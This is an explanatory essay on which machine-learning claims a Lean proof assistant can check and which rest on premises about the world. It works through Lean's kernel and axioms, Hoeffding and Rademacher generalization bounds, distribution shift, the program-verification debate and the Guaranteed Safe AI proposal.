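# Which machine-learning theory results a proof assistant can check, and which claims need experiments

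## What a proof assistant checks and what an experiment tests

A machine-learning program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that somebody wrote down. Some claims about such programs are mathematical, and a proof can settle them. One such claim is that if the examples arise in a certain way, the learned rule will, with high probability, make few mistakes. Other claims are about the world, for instance that a particular image classifier will label 95% of next month's photographs correctly. Testing that claim requires measurements, and some doubt will remain about the photographs nobody has looked at.

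The division matters more than it did a few years ago because programs can now check long proofs, and AI systems can write proofs in the form those programs require.

### A theorem in Lean

A proof assistant is a program that takes mathematical statements and proofs written as code and checks every step against a fixed set of rules. Examples include Rocq, Isabelle and Lean. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. It is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and AI systems that write formal proofs mostly use it too. The following line, from the beginners' chapter *Introduction to Lean*, is a complete theorem with its proof.

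```lean
theorem very_easy (P Q : Prop) (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : P) : Q := h1 h2
```

The first pair of brackets declares that P and Q stand for propositions, statements that are either true or false. The next two pairs hold the premises that P implies Q, labelled `h1`, and that P is true, labelled `h2`. The conclusion, Q, comes after the colon following the brackets. Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, and everything after it is the proof, which here is two labels side by side.

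Two labels can form a proof because Lean treats a proposition as a type. Every expression in Lean has a type, as the number 3 has the type "natural number", and the members of a proposition are its proofs. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If `h1` is that function and `h2` is a proof of P, then `h1 h2` applies the function to `h2` and gives a proof of Q. Writing `h2 h1` produces an error because `h2` is not a function. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that an expression has the right type. The Lean tutorial explains this in its chapter on propositions and proofs.

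That job is mechanical, and in Lean a small program called the kernel does it. The kernel works out the types of expressions, simplifies them, and tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it is small and separate from the rest of Lean to make the whole system more trustworthy. People can read a small program closely and write independent versions to compare with it.

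Most people write serious proofs with tactics rather than as bare expressions like `h1 h2`. Tactics are commands such as "do an induction" or "rewrite using this identity", and each one builds a piece of the expression that the kernel will check. The Lean reference manual points out that a faulty tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel checks what the tactic produced. A fault in the kernel itself could. Proofs from an AI system are safe to accept for the same reason, since the kernel's guarantee does not depend on how the proof was found. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) describes the usual loop: a model proposes a proof, the kernel rejects it, and the error message guides the next attempt.

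A proof in Lean needs far more detail than mathematicians write on paper. For example, over the natural numbers, n + 0 = n is true by definition in Lean, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction. Getting far at this level of detail requires a library of earlier results, which Mathlib supplies. It has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that it covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of what graduate students learn.

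To use a Mathlib theorem, an author applies it to proofs of its premises, as `h1` was applied to `h2` above. The textbook chapter *Basics* gives a simple example, Mathlib's theorem `le_trans`, which states that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. If `h` proves a ≤ b and `h'` proves b ≤ c, then `le_trans h h'` proves a ≤ c.

Bigger theorems ask for more. Statisticians often exchange a limit and an integral "by dominated convergence", a phrase that takes up half a line in a paper. In Lean, as Coretto shows, the author has to hand over four things:

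- a proof that each function in the sequence is measurable
- a dominating function, with a proof that its integral is finite
- a proof that the dominating function really does dominate the others, except on a set of probability zero
- a proof that the sequence converges, with the same exception

If one is missing, the file does not compile.

All this used to make formalization very laborious. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines and 11 days. Hales gives both figures. For much of mathematics, then, the labor involved no longer decides whether anyone checks a proof, and it becomes more interesting to ask which claims have a proof to check.

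### Gaps, axioms and premises

A Lean file can compile with unfinished proofs. The keyword `sorry` closes any open step without an argument, and authors use it as a placeholder while they work on something else. Lean issues a warning and continues compiling. The keyword relies on an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement.

An axiom in Lean is an unproved statement that any later proof may use. Anyone can declare one, and Lean cannot check that it is true or even consistent with the other axioms. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual demonstrates this in two lines, by declaring as an axiom that falsehood is true and then giving a valid proof that 2 = 5. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses just three axioms, all harmless: `propext` (two propositions that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (one may pick an element from any type that has one), and `Quot.sound`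 (when objects are grouped into classes by a relation, related objects belong to the same class).

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the proof uses, directly or through other theorems. For `very_easy` the list is empty. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof or a result it uses has a gap. An unfamiliar name means that somebody has added an assumption, and the proof is only as reliable as that assumption. If a proof uses Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, for a long calculation, the list includes an entry for that too. The check marks in the editor are not enough, because according to Lean's instructions for validating a proof, they appear beside a theorem even when an earlier result that it uses contains a `sorry`. Extra axioms are not rare. Coretto counts forty-four in StatLean, a statistics library, and most of them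 are standard results that the library has not proved.

The command does not list premises, which are part of the theorem's own statement, so a theorem can add no axioms and still assume a great deal. For example, Coretto's paper formalizes five classical results of statistics, and its files contain no `sorry` and no added axioms. One of the results describes the distribution of a standard estimator's errors in large samples. Its proof needs a case of the central limit theorem that was not in the February 2026 copy of Mathlib that Coretto used, so Coretto included that case as a premise. This is legitimate, since anyone who reads the statement can see the premise. But the kernel certifies only that the conclusion follows from the premises. It does not check whether the premises are true or whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

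In pure mathematics, someone can later prove a premise of this kind, as has since happened in Mathlib with the central limit theorem. But some premises in machine learning are about photographs, patients or fruit, and no later version of Mathlib will contain a proof of those.

### A small classifier

*Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), gives the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's color and softness whether it will be tasty. The newcomer buys some papayas at the market, notes the color and softness of each, and tastes them.

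In the textbook's mathematical version, each kind of papaya, such as soft and orange or hard and green, turns up in the market with some probability. These probabilities make up the *distribution*, D. A function f gives each papaya's true label, 1 for tasty and 0 for not. The newcomer knows neither D nor f, and has only a *training sample* of m labeled papayas, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ). Learning theory usually assumes *independent sampling*, often written i.i.d., which means that each papaya in the sample comes from the same distribution D and no draw affects another. Buying all fifty from one stall whose owner picked them from one tree would break this assumption.

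The newcomer, or a learning algorithm, uses the sample to produce a *predictor* h, a rule that assigns a label to any papaya. A *loss* scores a single prediction. We use the simplest loss here, which is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Most of learning theory concerns two quantities, each a different average of the loss.

> training error of h = (number of i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / m
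>
> risk of h = probability that h(x) ≠ f(x), when x comes from D

Anyone with the sample can compute the training error. The newcomer cares about the risk, but computing it requires knowing D and f.

Training error and risk can differ greatly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an example in which papayas are spread evenly over a square of area 2, and the tasty ones fill an inner square of area 1. Their predictor memorizes the sample. It returns the recorded label for a papaya identical to one in the sample and "not tasty" for every other papaya. Its training error is zero, but its risk is 1/2, because a new papaya has probability zero of exactly matching a memorized one, and half of new papayas are tasty. This is an extreme case of overfitting. A *generalization bound* is a theorem that limits how far the risk can exceed the training error. Any such theorem needs a premise that rules out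 the memorizer, such as a restriction on which predictors the algorithm may choose from.

### Measuring the classifier

The newcomer can learn about the risk more directly by setting aside some papayas as a *held-out test set*, which plays no part in the training, and counting the mistakes that the finished predictor makes on it. If the predictor gets 80 out of 1,000 wrong, the test error is 8%. That figure is an observation about those 1,000 papayas.

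Getting from those papayas to the others takes an inference, and the inference has an error of its own. For a test set of n examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result of probability theory, gives

> P( |test error − risk| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

With n = 1,000 and t = 0.043, the right-hand side is just under 5%, so a procedure that reports "8%, give or take 4.3 points" will be wrong at most one time in twenty. Four times as many test papayas would halve the margin. The inequality is a theorem that a kernel can check, but it has two factual premises about what the newcomer did: the test papayas were independent draws from D, and the predictor was final before anyone looked at them.

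The requirement that the predictor be final is easy to break without noticing. If a thousand predictors guess by tossing a coin and all are tried on the same hundred papayas, the best of them will get about 66 right. It has no skill, and on the next hundred it will get about 50. Something similar can happen to a whole research field. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks, public data sets on which researchers compare their models, became the dominant method of evaluation in machine learning. One of the oldest is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. That is roughly 13 mistakes on the usual test set of 10,000 images, which taken by itself would put the risk between 0.07% and 0.22%. But researchers have been choosing among methods by their scores on these same images for decades, so the calculation understates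 the best method's risk by an unknown amount. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports this as one of the critics' standing complaints, along with the many reasons why benchmark results fail to carry over to the real world.

One of those reasons is *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it is used on. It can greatly increase a model's risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose the papaya predictor errs on 2% of red papayas and 40% of green ones. In a market where 90% of papayas are red, its risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. In a market where 90% are green, its risk is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.2%. Even a very large, perfectly conducted test in the red market would still give a figure near 5.8%. In this example, only the mix of papayas changes. The labels can change too. If growers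 introduce a variety that is sweet while still green, the error rates for each color will also be out of date.

If the new market is already open, experimenters can buy a sample there and test again, but often it is not open yet. Nobody can sample next year's harvest, so a claim about it has to rest on tests in other years and markets, and on a judgment that next year will resemble them. Hoeffding's inequality does not bound the error in that judgment, so experimenters have to estimate it another way, usually from how far off similar predictions have been.

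A last piece of Lean puts the proof and the papayas side by side. With Mathlib loaded, the kernel accepts this:

```lean
theorem small_risk (risk trainErr gap eps : ℝ)
    (h1 : risk ≤ trainErr + gap)
    (h2 : trainErr + gap ≤ eps) :
    risk ≤ eps := le_trans h1 h2
```

This theorem holds for any four real numbers, and naming one of them `risk` doesn't make it the risk of a predictor. A better version would define the risk through a probability distribution, as above, and would prove `h1` from independent sampling and a restricted choice of predictors instead of assuming it. It would still assume independent sampling, and someone would have to investigate whether the papayas on an actual market stall satisfy that assumption. For any claim about a learning system, then, one can ask how much of it a kernel could check, how much requires data, and whether the proof covers what people wanted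 to know.

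## How a claim about a learning system divides into a theorem and premises about the world

A proof assistant's kernel does not check whether a theorem's premises are true, so anyone who applies the theorem to a working system must also claim that the premises hold for the streets, cameras or patients involved.

Premises are easy to lose track of. The five classical results that Coretto formalized needed a total of 32 mathematical conditions. The source textbooks and papers stated 22 of these and left 9 implicit. The last one was a gap that has a known repair. The usual argument relies on a law of large numbers that does not cover the step in question.

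### A camera that meets more nights than expected

A classifier decides whether an image from a street camera shows a pedestrian. It errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. Its developers test it on 10,000 images from a source that is 90% day images, so its risk on that source is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

The developers don't know that figure. They have only a count of mistakes, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the count is likely to stray. Setting its right-hand side to 5% gives the margin:

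> 2·exp(−2 × 10,000 × t²) = 0.05, so t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136

The test error is therefore within 1.36 percentage points of the risk with probability at least 95%. If the classifier gets 380 images wrong, the developers can report a risk between about 2.4% and 5.2%.

A city then installs the camera on a street where half the images are taken at night. The error rate there is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, more than twice the top of the reported range. The inequality still holds and the developers' arithmetic was correct, but they applied the result to the images the camera would take in use, which came from a different distribution than the test images. As with the papayas, a larger test of the same sort would not have helped. A million images would only have narrowed the margin to 0.14 points around the same 3.8%.

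To get from the inequality to "this camera will be wrong at most 5.2% of the time", the developers need all of the following:

- The test images were independent draws from one distribution.
- The images in use come from that same distribution.
- Nobody adjusted the classifier after seeing its test results.
- The labels on the test images are right.
- The installed camera runs the classifier that the developers tested.

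Any of these premises can fail. Suppose the 10,000 test images are video frames, with a hundred nearly identical frames of each scene. The test set then contains only about 100 independent scenes, and the correct margin is 13.6 points instead of 1.36.

The inequality can also help expose a false premise. Suppose the city checks 10,000 independently drawn images from its own street and finds 1,100 mistakes, against 380 in the developers' test. If both samples came from one distribution, at least one of the two error rates would have to differ from the risk by at least 3.6 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below one in ten billion. So some premise is false, but someone has to look at the images to find out which one.

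### Four kinds of claim

Claims about learning systems fall into four kinds, according to what they rest on.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Hoeffding's inequality, for every distribution and every fixed classifier | A proof covering all cases that meet the premises |
| Computation | This classifier mislabels 380 of the 10,000 images in this file | Arithmetic on one fixed, finite object |
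| Applied theorem | On this street the classifier's error rate is between 2.4% and 5.2% | A theorem, plus premises that someone has measured or assumed |
| Observed regularity | Classifiers trained mostly on day images do worse at night | Repeated observation, with no derivation |

The wording of a claim does not always show which kind it is. For example, a fixed model's score on a fixed file is a computation, though papers report it as an experimental result. The model is a finite list of numbers, the file is a finite list of images and labels, and the rules of arithmetic are exact once they include the machine's rounding. A proof assistant's kernel could in principle confirm the score, as it could confirm a very long multiplication, but in practice people run the program and trust the machine.

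A claim about the same model's score on next month's images is empirical, because those images don't exist yet. An argument for it has to be either an applied theorem, with a premise about how the images will arise, or an extrapolation from earlier months. Once someone has collected and labeled the images, checking the claim is also a computation.

A computation can confirm that the file labels image 212 as showing a pedestrian, but not that a pedestrian was there. If annotators mislabeled 1% of the images, the score could be off by as much as one percentage point, and no proof about the file would reveal the error.

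Sometimes the experimenters can make a premise true themselves. Suppose the city holds an archive of ten million labeled images and has a computer draw 10,000 of them at random, allowing repeats. Independence then follows from how the computer drew the sample, provided its random-number generator is sound, and requires no assumption about traffic. The inequality bounds the error over the whole archive, however the images were collected. The premise is about as safe as an applied theorem's can be, but the bound covers only the archive and not next year's images.

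A very long computation can establish that a particular network, trained on particular data from a particular random seed, ends with zero training error. The broader claim that networks of this sort usually end with zero training error is an observed regularity, unless somebody proves a theorem whose premises those networks meet.

### The dispute over proving programs correct

For decades, computer scientists argued over this division as it applies to ordinary programs. Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what it should do. C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, wrote in 1969 that programming is an exact science, in which one can in principle deduce from a program's text everything it will do in a given environment.

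De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, answered that verification was bound to fail. Their main argument was that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues read, retell, generalize and use its proof, and find mistakes in the process. Even so, the flaw in Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem went unnoticed for eleven years, until Heawood found it. Verifications never get this scrutiny, they argued, because nobody can bear to read them. Their hypothetical example was a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification. They concluded that a verification without readers gives nobody a reason to believe anything.

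The weak premise here is that people must read each proof to believe it. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of readers' letters in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct. Another correspondent, who worked on verification, pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, a pioneer of both AI and program verification, added that researchers had expected from the start that the proofs would be too long and dull for people, and had always meant computers to check them. He also observed that a verifier is a single program, so it can be worth a great deal of human scrutiny.

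Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes seL4, the core of an operating system, as fully verified in all its functions. De Millo and colleagues were wrong to think that an automatic verifier would always output "NOT VERIFIED" for any real program, and that trusting one would be blind faith. When AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the result did not depend on anyone reading them. Readers now look instead at the kernel, the definitions and the formal statement.

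They also argued that small verifications would not add up to large ones, because changing a single line can break a program. The verification researcher replied in a letter that proofs, like programs, can be built from parts. Once someone has proved what each of n subroutines does, they can use those n results to prove what the main program does, and most of the proofs remain valid after a careful change to one subroutine. Mathlib grows in much the same way, with new proofs using results already in the library.

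Their argument that verification would take too much work held up better. Verification stayed rare, and in 1995 Hoare partly withdrew his 1969 vision. He wrote, in a passage later quoted in Communications of the ACM, that the world "does not suffer significantly" from the problems the research had set out to solve. The paper also mentions the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which engineers knew from years of tests and daily use to be better than its predecessor before anyone could prove it. People were right to rely on that evidence while there was no proof.

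No reply has refuted the paper's argument that at least one step between what people want from a program and the program itself must be informal, because what they want is informal and the program is formal. The verification researcher conceded this outright. One can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what its users wanted. A verified billing program may still send out a check for $0.00 because its specification doesn't rule that out. A third correspondent, Richard Hill, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations in which requests for enhancements took 40% of maintenance time, against 17% for emergency fixes and routine debugging. On those figures, wrong or changing specifications took more maintenance time than bugs did.

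The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that verification is impossible even in principle. The logician Jon Barwise took up the controversy in a column for mathematicians, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which repeats a critics' summary of the argument in three steps:

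1. The purpose of verification is to guarantee by mathematics how a program will perform.
2. Mathematics can give such a guarantee for an algorithm, which is abstract, but not for a program that a machine can execute.
3. There is little to gain, and much to lose, from trying to guarantee what nobody can guarantee.

Fetzer accepted this summary, as long as the purpose in the opening step was understood as the one that verifiers themselves professed.

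The dispute was angriest over whether researchers in program verification had ever promised absolute guarantees. In *Editorial Process Verification* (Communications of the ACM, March 1989), ten researchers denied that their field did so and accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. Fetzer pointed to Hoare and to Edsger Dijkstra, another founder of the field. Hoare's writings support both sides to some extent. In a passage that Rapaport reproduces in *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), Hoare looks forward to predicting results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". This allows for hardware failure but not for errors in the program's description of its surroundings. When Barwise quoted Hoare's 1969 sentence without the words "in any given environment", the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain. Barwise replied that restoring the words would not settle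 the matter, because "environment" could mean the real surroundings of a physical computer or a mathematical description of them.

Fetzer made his claim about machines because a computer is a physical system, and people learn how physical systems behave only from experience. Three of the critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, answered that the gap between a physical device and its mathematical model is tiny. They said that a physical AND gate, a circuit that should switch on only when both its inputs are on, does not always match the mathematical AND function but comes close enough for the difference not to matter. They argued that if there were no connection between the two, physical science would be impossible.

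Barwise's answer is the most useful one for learning systems. He agrees with Fetzer that a correctness proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and he calls mistaking a model for the thing it describes the "Fallacy of Identification". How well the model fits the computer is an empirical question. But engineers have unusually good models of computers because they designed them, so a genuine proof is good evidence about what the physical machine will do.

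If that is right, the pessimistic last step does not follow. Engineers rely on applied mathematics every day without certainty about the physical world. Paulson, who also wrote against Fetzer in 1989, considers the argument valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4 still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it does not cover, speed, and whether the interface is what they intended. The bugs that other researchers found in CompCert, a verified C compiler, were in its unverified parts. Fetzer's position was also milder than the summary suggests. In reply to the ten researchers, Fetzer denied having called verification useless and said only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, a view that few of the critics would have disputed.

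Barwise thought the computer was much easier to model than its surroundings and users. McCarthy makes the same point with a program that directs landings at an airport. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For instance, the program clears an airplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets that specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that the airplanes land safely, which depends on sensors that work, radio messages that get through, pilots who obey, airplanes that function, and no airplanes that ignore the system. This can be proved only within a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes, and the proof's value depends on how good that theory is.

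For McCarthy's landing program, the specification that relates inputs to outputs is pure mathematics, and an engineer can write down when the runway counts as clear. Learned classifiers lack even this kind of specification. Developers train a classifier because nobody can write down, for example, which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making the theory of a system's surroundings an explicit part of the claim. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, because relying on any test means assuming that its inputs resemble those in use. One of their examples is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. People may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but that estimate could stop holding if other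 drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Even if conditions stay the same, the inference is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing its first million without one.

An AI system is guaranteed safe, in their sense, if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
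- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world is as the model describes, or bounds the probability that it does not

For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would cover other road users, the weather and the time of day, and developers would learn parts of it from data. Because the specification applies to the whole car, it can refer to collisions and distances without anyone having to define a pedestrian in pixels. But the world model must then include how often the camera misses pedestrians, a rate that comes from tests like the one that gave 3.8%.

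The proposal also includes monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the car is driving, and switch to a backup system if they don't. On the city's street, such a monitor would have been simple and effective. After a hundred images, it would have counted about fifty night images instead of the ten the model predicted. But a monitor can detect only the kinds of change that somebody anticipated, so it might miss a new type of headlight glare.

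Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately, so we can learn little about what will happen from a proof relative to the model. They give three answers.

A model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, whatever happened before, then a system that is provably safe within the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks quickly as n grows. With ε at one in 10,000, it is 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. A car making ten decisions a second reaches 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. The value of ε also has to be justified. Supporting one in 10,000 with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 30,000 independent steps without an error, under the conditions of use.

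They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This seems less convincing, because the system's model might be in a form that no person can read and no verifier can use. The paper accepts that for human behavior there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Planning also requires less than a guarantee does, since a planner needs to predict only one route to its goal, while a safety proof has to cover every route to harm.

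Their last answer is that the objection applies to every approach to safety, since all of them depend on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Barwise's reply to Fetzer was much the same. It is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing because testing seems to require no assumptions. The camera's developers, for example, assumed a particular share of night images without ever writing it down. But some approaches require more assumptions than others. A test on the city's own street would have measured the 11% directly, with no theory of darkness, lenses or pedestrians. A proof from a world model would need those theories to be roughly right, but it could cover situations that nobody has been able to test.

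A developer can also assume less and accept a weaker conclusion. For human behavior, the paper suggests that the model specify a set of possible behaviors and that the verifier check the system against all of them, so that nobody has to predict which will occur. Similarly, if the camera's day and night error rates stay fixed, its overall error cannot exceed 20% whatever the mix of images. That guarantee requires no traffic forecast, but it is so weak that most cities would not buy a camera because of it.

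Some critics object more to how formal verification is promoted than to the method itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports it as one approach among several but says that many papers "substantially over-claim". In 1989, John Dobson and Brian Randell, commenting on Fetzer, accused verifiers of overselling their work. The word "guaranteed" is open to the same complaint, because a reader who misses the reference to a world model will take it as a promise about the world.

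The proof contributes much more to some of the paper's examples than to others. For an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust, the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and possible attacker actions, and most of the guarantee is a theorem about the two programs. A system that diagnoses diseases, by contrast, needs a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would be insufficient for questions of that sort. Whether a molecule is toxic to people, for example, depends on facts about human cells that someone has to find out by observation.

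## Theorems about learning that have been proved in Lean

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a classifier's error on its own training images, because the learning algorithm chose the classifier to fit them. A generalization bound avoids this problem by holding for every predictor the algorithm could have chosen. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2026) proves a standard bound of this kind in Lean.

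### Fitting random signs

The more flexible a class of predictors is, the less a good fit to the training sample tells us. *Rademacher complexity* measures flexibility by how well the class can fit noise. Take n examples, z₁ to zₙ, and toss a fair coin for each, writing σ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the function in the class whose values agree best with the signs, and average its score over all possible tosses:

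> complexity on a sample = average over all sign patterns of the largest value, over f in the class, of (σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)) / n

Averaging this over all samples of size n gives the complexity Rₙ.

Suppose there are two examples and the class has only two rules, "always +1" and "always −1". If the coins agree, one of the rules matches both signs and scores 1. If they differ, both rules score 0. The average, which is the complexity of the class, is 1/2. A class with all four ways of labeling the two examples scores 1 every time, because it can fit any noise. With 10,000 examples, the complexity of the two constant rules falls to about 0.008, while a class with every possible labeling still has complexity 1.

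A linear predictor multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is the inner product of a weight vector w and an input vector x. If w has length at most W and every input has length at most X, the complexity is at most XW/√n. The proof is short:

1. The signed average is the inner product of w with the vector (σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)/n, so it is at most W times that vector's length.
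2. Squaring the length of σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ gives n squared lengths, each at most X², and many cross terms. Each cross term contains a product of two different signs, which averages to zero over the coin tosses.
3. The sum therefore has an average length of at most X√n, and dividing by n gives the result.

The Lean proof follows the same route. Its bound does not depend on the number of features, which is a large advantage over bounds that count predictors. Bagnall and Stewart formalized a bound of that kind, for finite classes, in the proof assistant Rocq in 2019. For a class of N predictors and n training examples, such a bound limits the gap between risk and training error to √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. A linear predictor with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.05, which is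 uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

### From complexity to risk

For losses between 0 and 1, the Rademacher bound holds for all predictors in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample:

> risk ≤ training error + 2Rₙ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here Rₙ is the complexity of the loss functions, which map a labeled example to a predictor's loss on it. Let G be the largest value of risk minus training error over the class. The proof first bounds the average of G and then shows that G rarely goes far above its average.

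The argument for the average is called *symmetrization*. It introduces a second independent sample of n examples. A predictor's risk equals its expected average loss on that second sample, so the average of G is at most the expected largest difference between average losses on the two samples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of the i-th term in this difference. The swap changes no probabilities, because all the examples are independent draws from one distribution. We can therefore decide each swap by a coin toss, which puts random signs in front of the terms. Each sample then contributes at most Rₙ, so the average of G is at most 2Rₙ.

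The other half of the proof uses *bounded differences*. Replacing one training example changes any predictor's training error by at most 1/n, so it changes G by at most 1/n too. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of independent examples with this property:

> P( G ≥ average of G + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the last term of the bound.

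For a numerical example, let W and X both be 1 and let the labels be +1 and −1. Use a loss that is 1 if the prediction has the wrong sign and falls in a straight line to 0 as the prediction goes from 0 to 1 in the right direction. This loss is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that it never changes by more than the prediction does. A result called the contraction inequality shows that applying such a loss does not increase the complexity, so Rₙ is at most 1/√n. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is

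> 2 × 0.01 + √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.020 + 0.012 = 0.032

If the average loss on the training sample is 10%, the risk is at most about 13.2%. The share of wrong labels is no higher than the risk, because this loss is at least 1 whenever the label is wrong.

Restricting weight vectors to length 1 makes the gap smaller than it would usually be. Such a vector outputs 1 only for an input of length 1 that points in the same direction, so a training loss of 10% is possible only if the inputs lie close to a single line. Allowing weight vectors of length 10 makes a low training loss much easier to reach, but it raises 2Rₙ from 0.02 to 0.2, and lowering it to 0.02 again would take a million examples. For large neural networks, bounds of this type are often too loose to be useful.

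### The premises in the Lean statement

The main theorem in Lean bounds the deviation between training error and risk in both directions, so its version of the complexity has an absolute value around the signed average. Its important premises, with `f i` for the loss of predictor number i, are these:

- `Countable ι`: a list, possibly infinite, can contain every predictor in the class.
- `∀ i, Measurable (f i)`: each loss function is regular enough for probabilities about it to make sense.
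- `∀ i x, |f i x| ≤ b`: no predictor has a loss above b in size on any possible example.
- `IsProbabilityMeasure μ`: the probabilities in the distribution μ add up to 1.

The conclusion is that the deviation reaches 2Rₙ + ε with probability at most exp(−ε²n/(2b²)). With b = 1, the last term of our example becomes 0.024 instead of the textbook 0.012, because values between −1 and 1 have twice the range of values between 0 and 1. Citing this theorem for the textbook figure would go slightly beyond what the kernel checked.

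The assumption of independent sampling appears in the theorem's conclusion, not in the list of premises. The symbol μⁿ there stands for the probabilities of n independent draws from μ. Sonoda and colleagues chose this form because independence then follows from the construction and no theorem has to assume it separately. The mathematics is the same either way, but independence is one of the assumptions most likely to fail in practice, and someone who compares a data set with only the listed premises could forget to check it. For example, they might not ask whether a hundred video frames of one street corner are independent draws.

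The countability premise is less restrictive than it looks. Linear predictors with real-number weights are uncountable, and the largest of uncountably many measurable functions may not be measurable, in which case a probability for it may not exist. Sonoda and colleagues proved another version for classes in which a countable set of predictors comes arbitrarily close to all the others, as those with rational weights do. This version also requires each example's loss to vary continuously with the weights and the class to meet a technical condition. They could not find this combination of conditions in the standard texts. The straight-line loss in our example satisfies the continuity condition, but a loss that counts wrong labels does not, because a tiny change in the weights can flip a label. The countable version still covers that loss for any classifier on a real computer, which can store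 only finitely many different weights.

The library also contains the XW/√n bound for linear predictors, but not the contraction inequality, which Sonoda and colleagues list as future work. The figure of 0.032 depends on that inequality, so one step in its derivation is proved on paper but not in the library.

The project took more than two years, and most of the work was manual. At first, language models produced code for an older version of Lean. From mid-2025 they could handle routine steps, such as converting between types of numbers, but they could not reliably construct full proofs.

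### Sharper bounds and the work of AI agents

The Rademacher bound covers the whole class, including bad predictors that no sensible algorithm would choose. *Localization* gives sharper results by restricting the analysis to predictors close to the best one. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) builds the tools for this in Lean.

One of them is Dudley's entropy integral. Suppose that every function in a class has a random score, and that functions close to each other tend to have similar scores. The theorem bounds the average of the highest score. It uses the *covering number* N(ε), the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together cover the class:

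> average of the highest score ≤ 12√2 · σ · ∫₀ᴰ √(ln N(ε)) dε

D is at least the largest distance between two functions in the class, and σ sets the scale of the noise. The proof uses *chaining*, which approximates each function by a nearby center from a coarse covering, then by one from a covering with half the radius, and so on. Each covering has finitely many centers, and successive centers are close together, so the scores change little at each stage. Adding up the changes gives the integral. Sonoda and colleagues formalized a related version for random signs.

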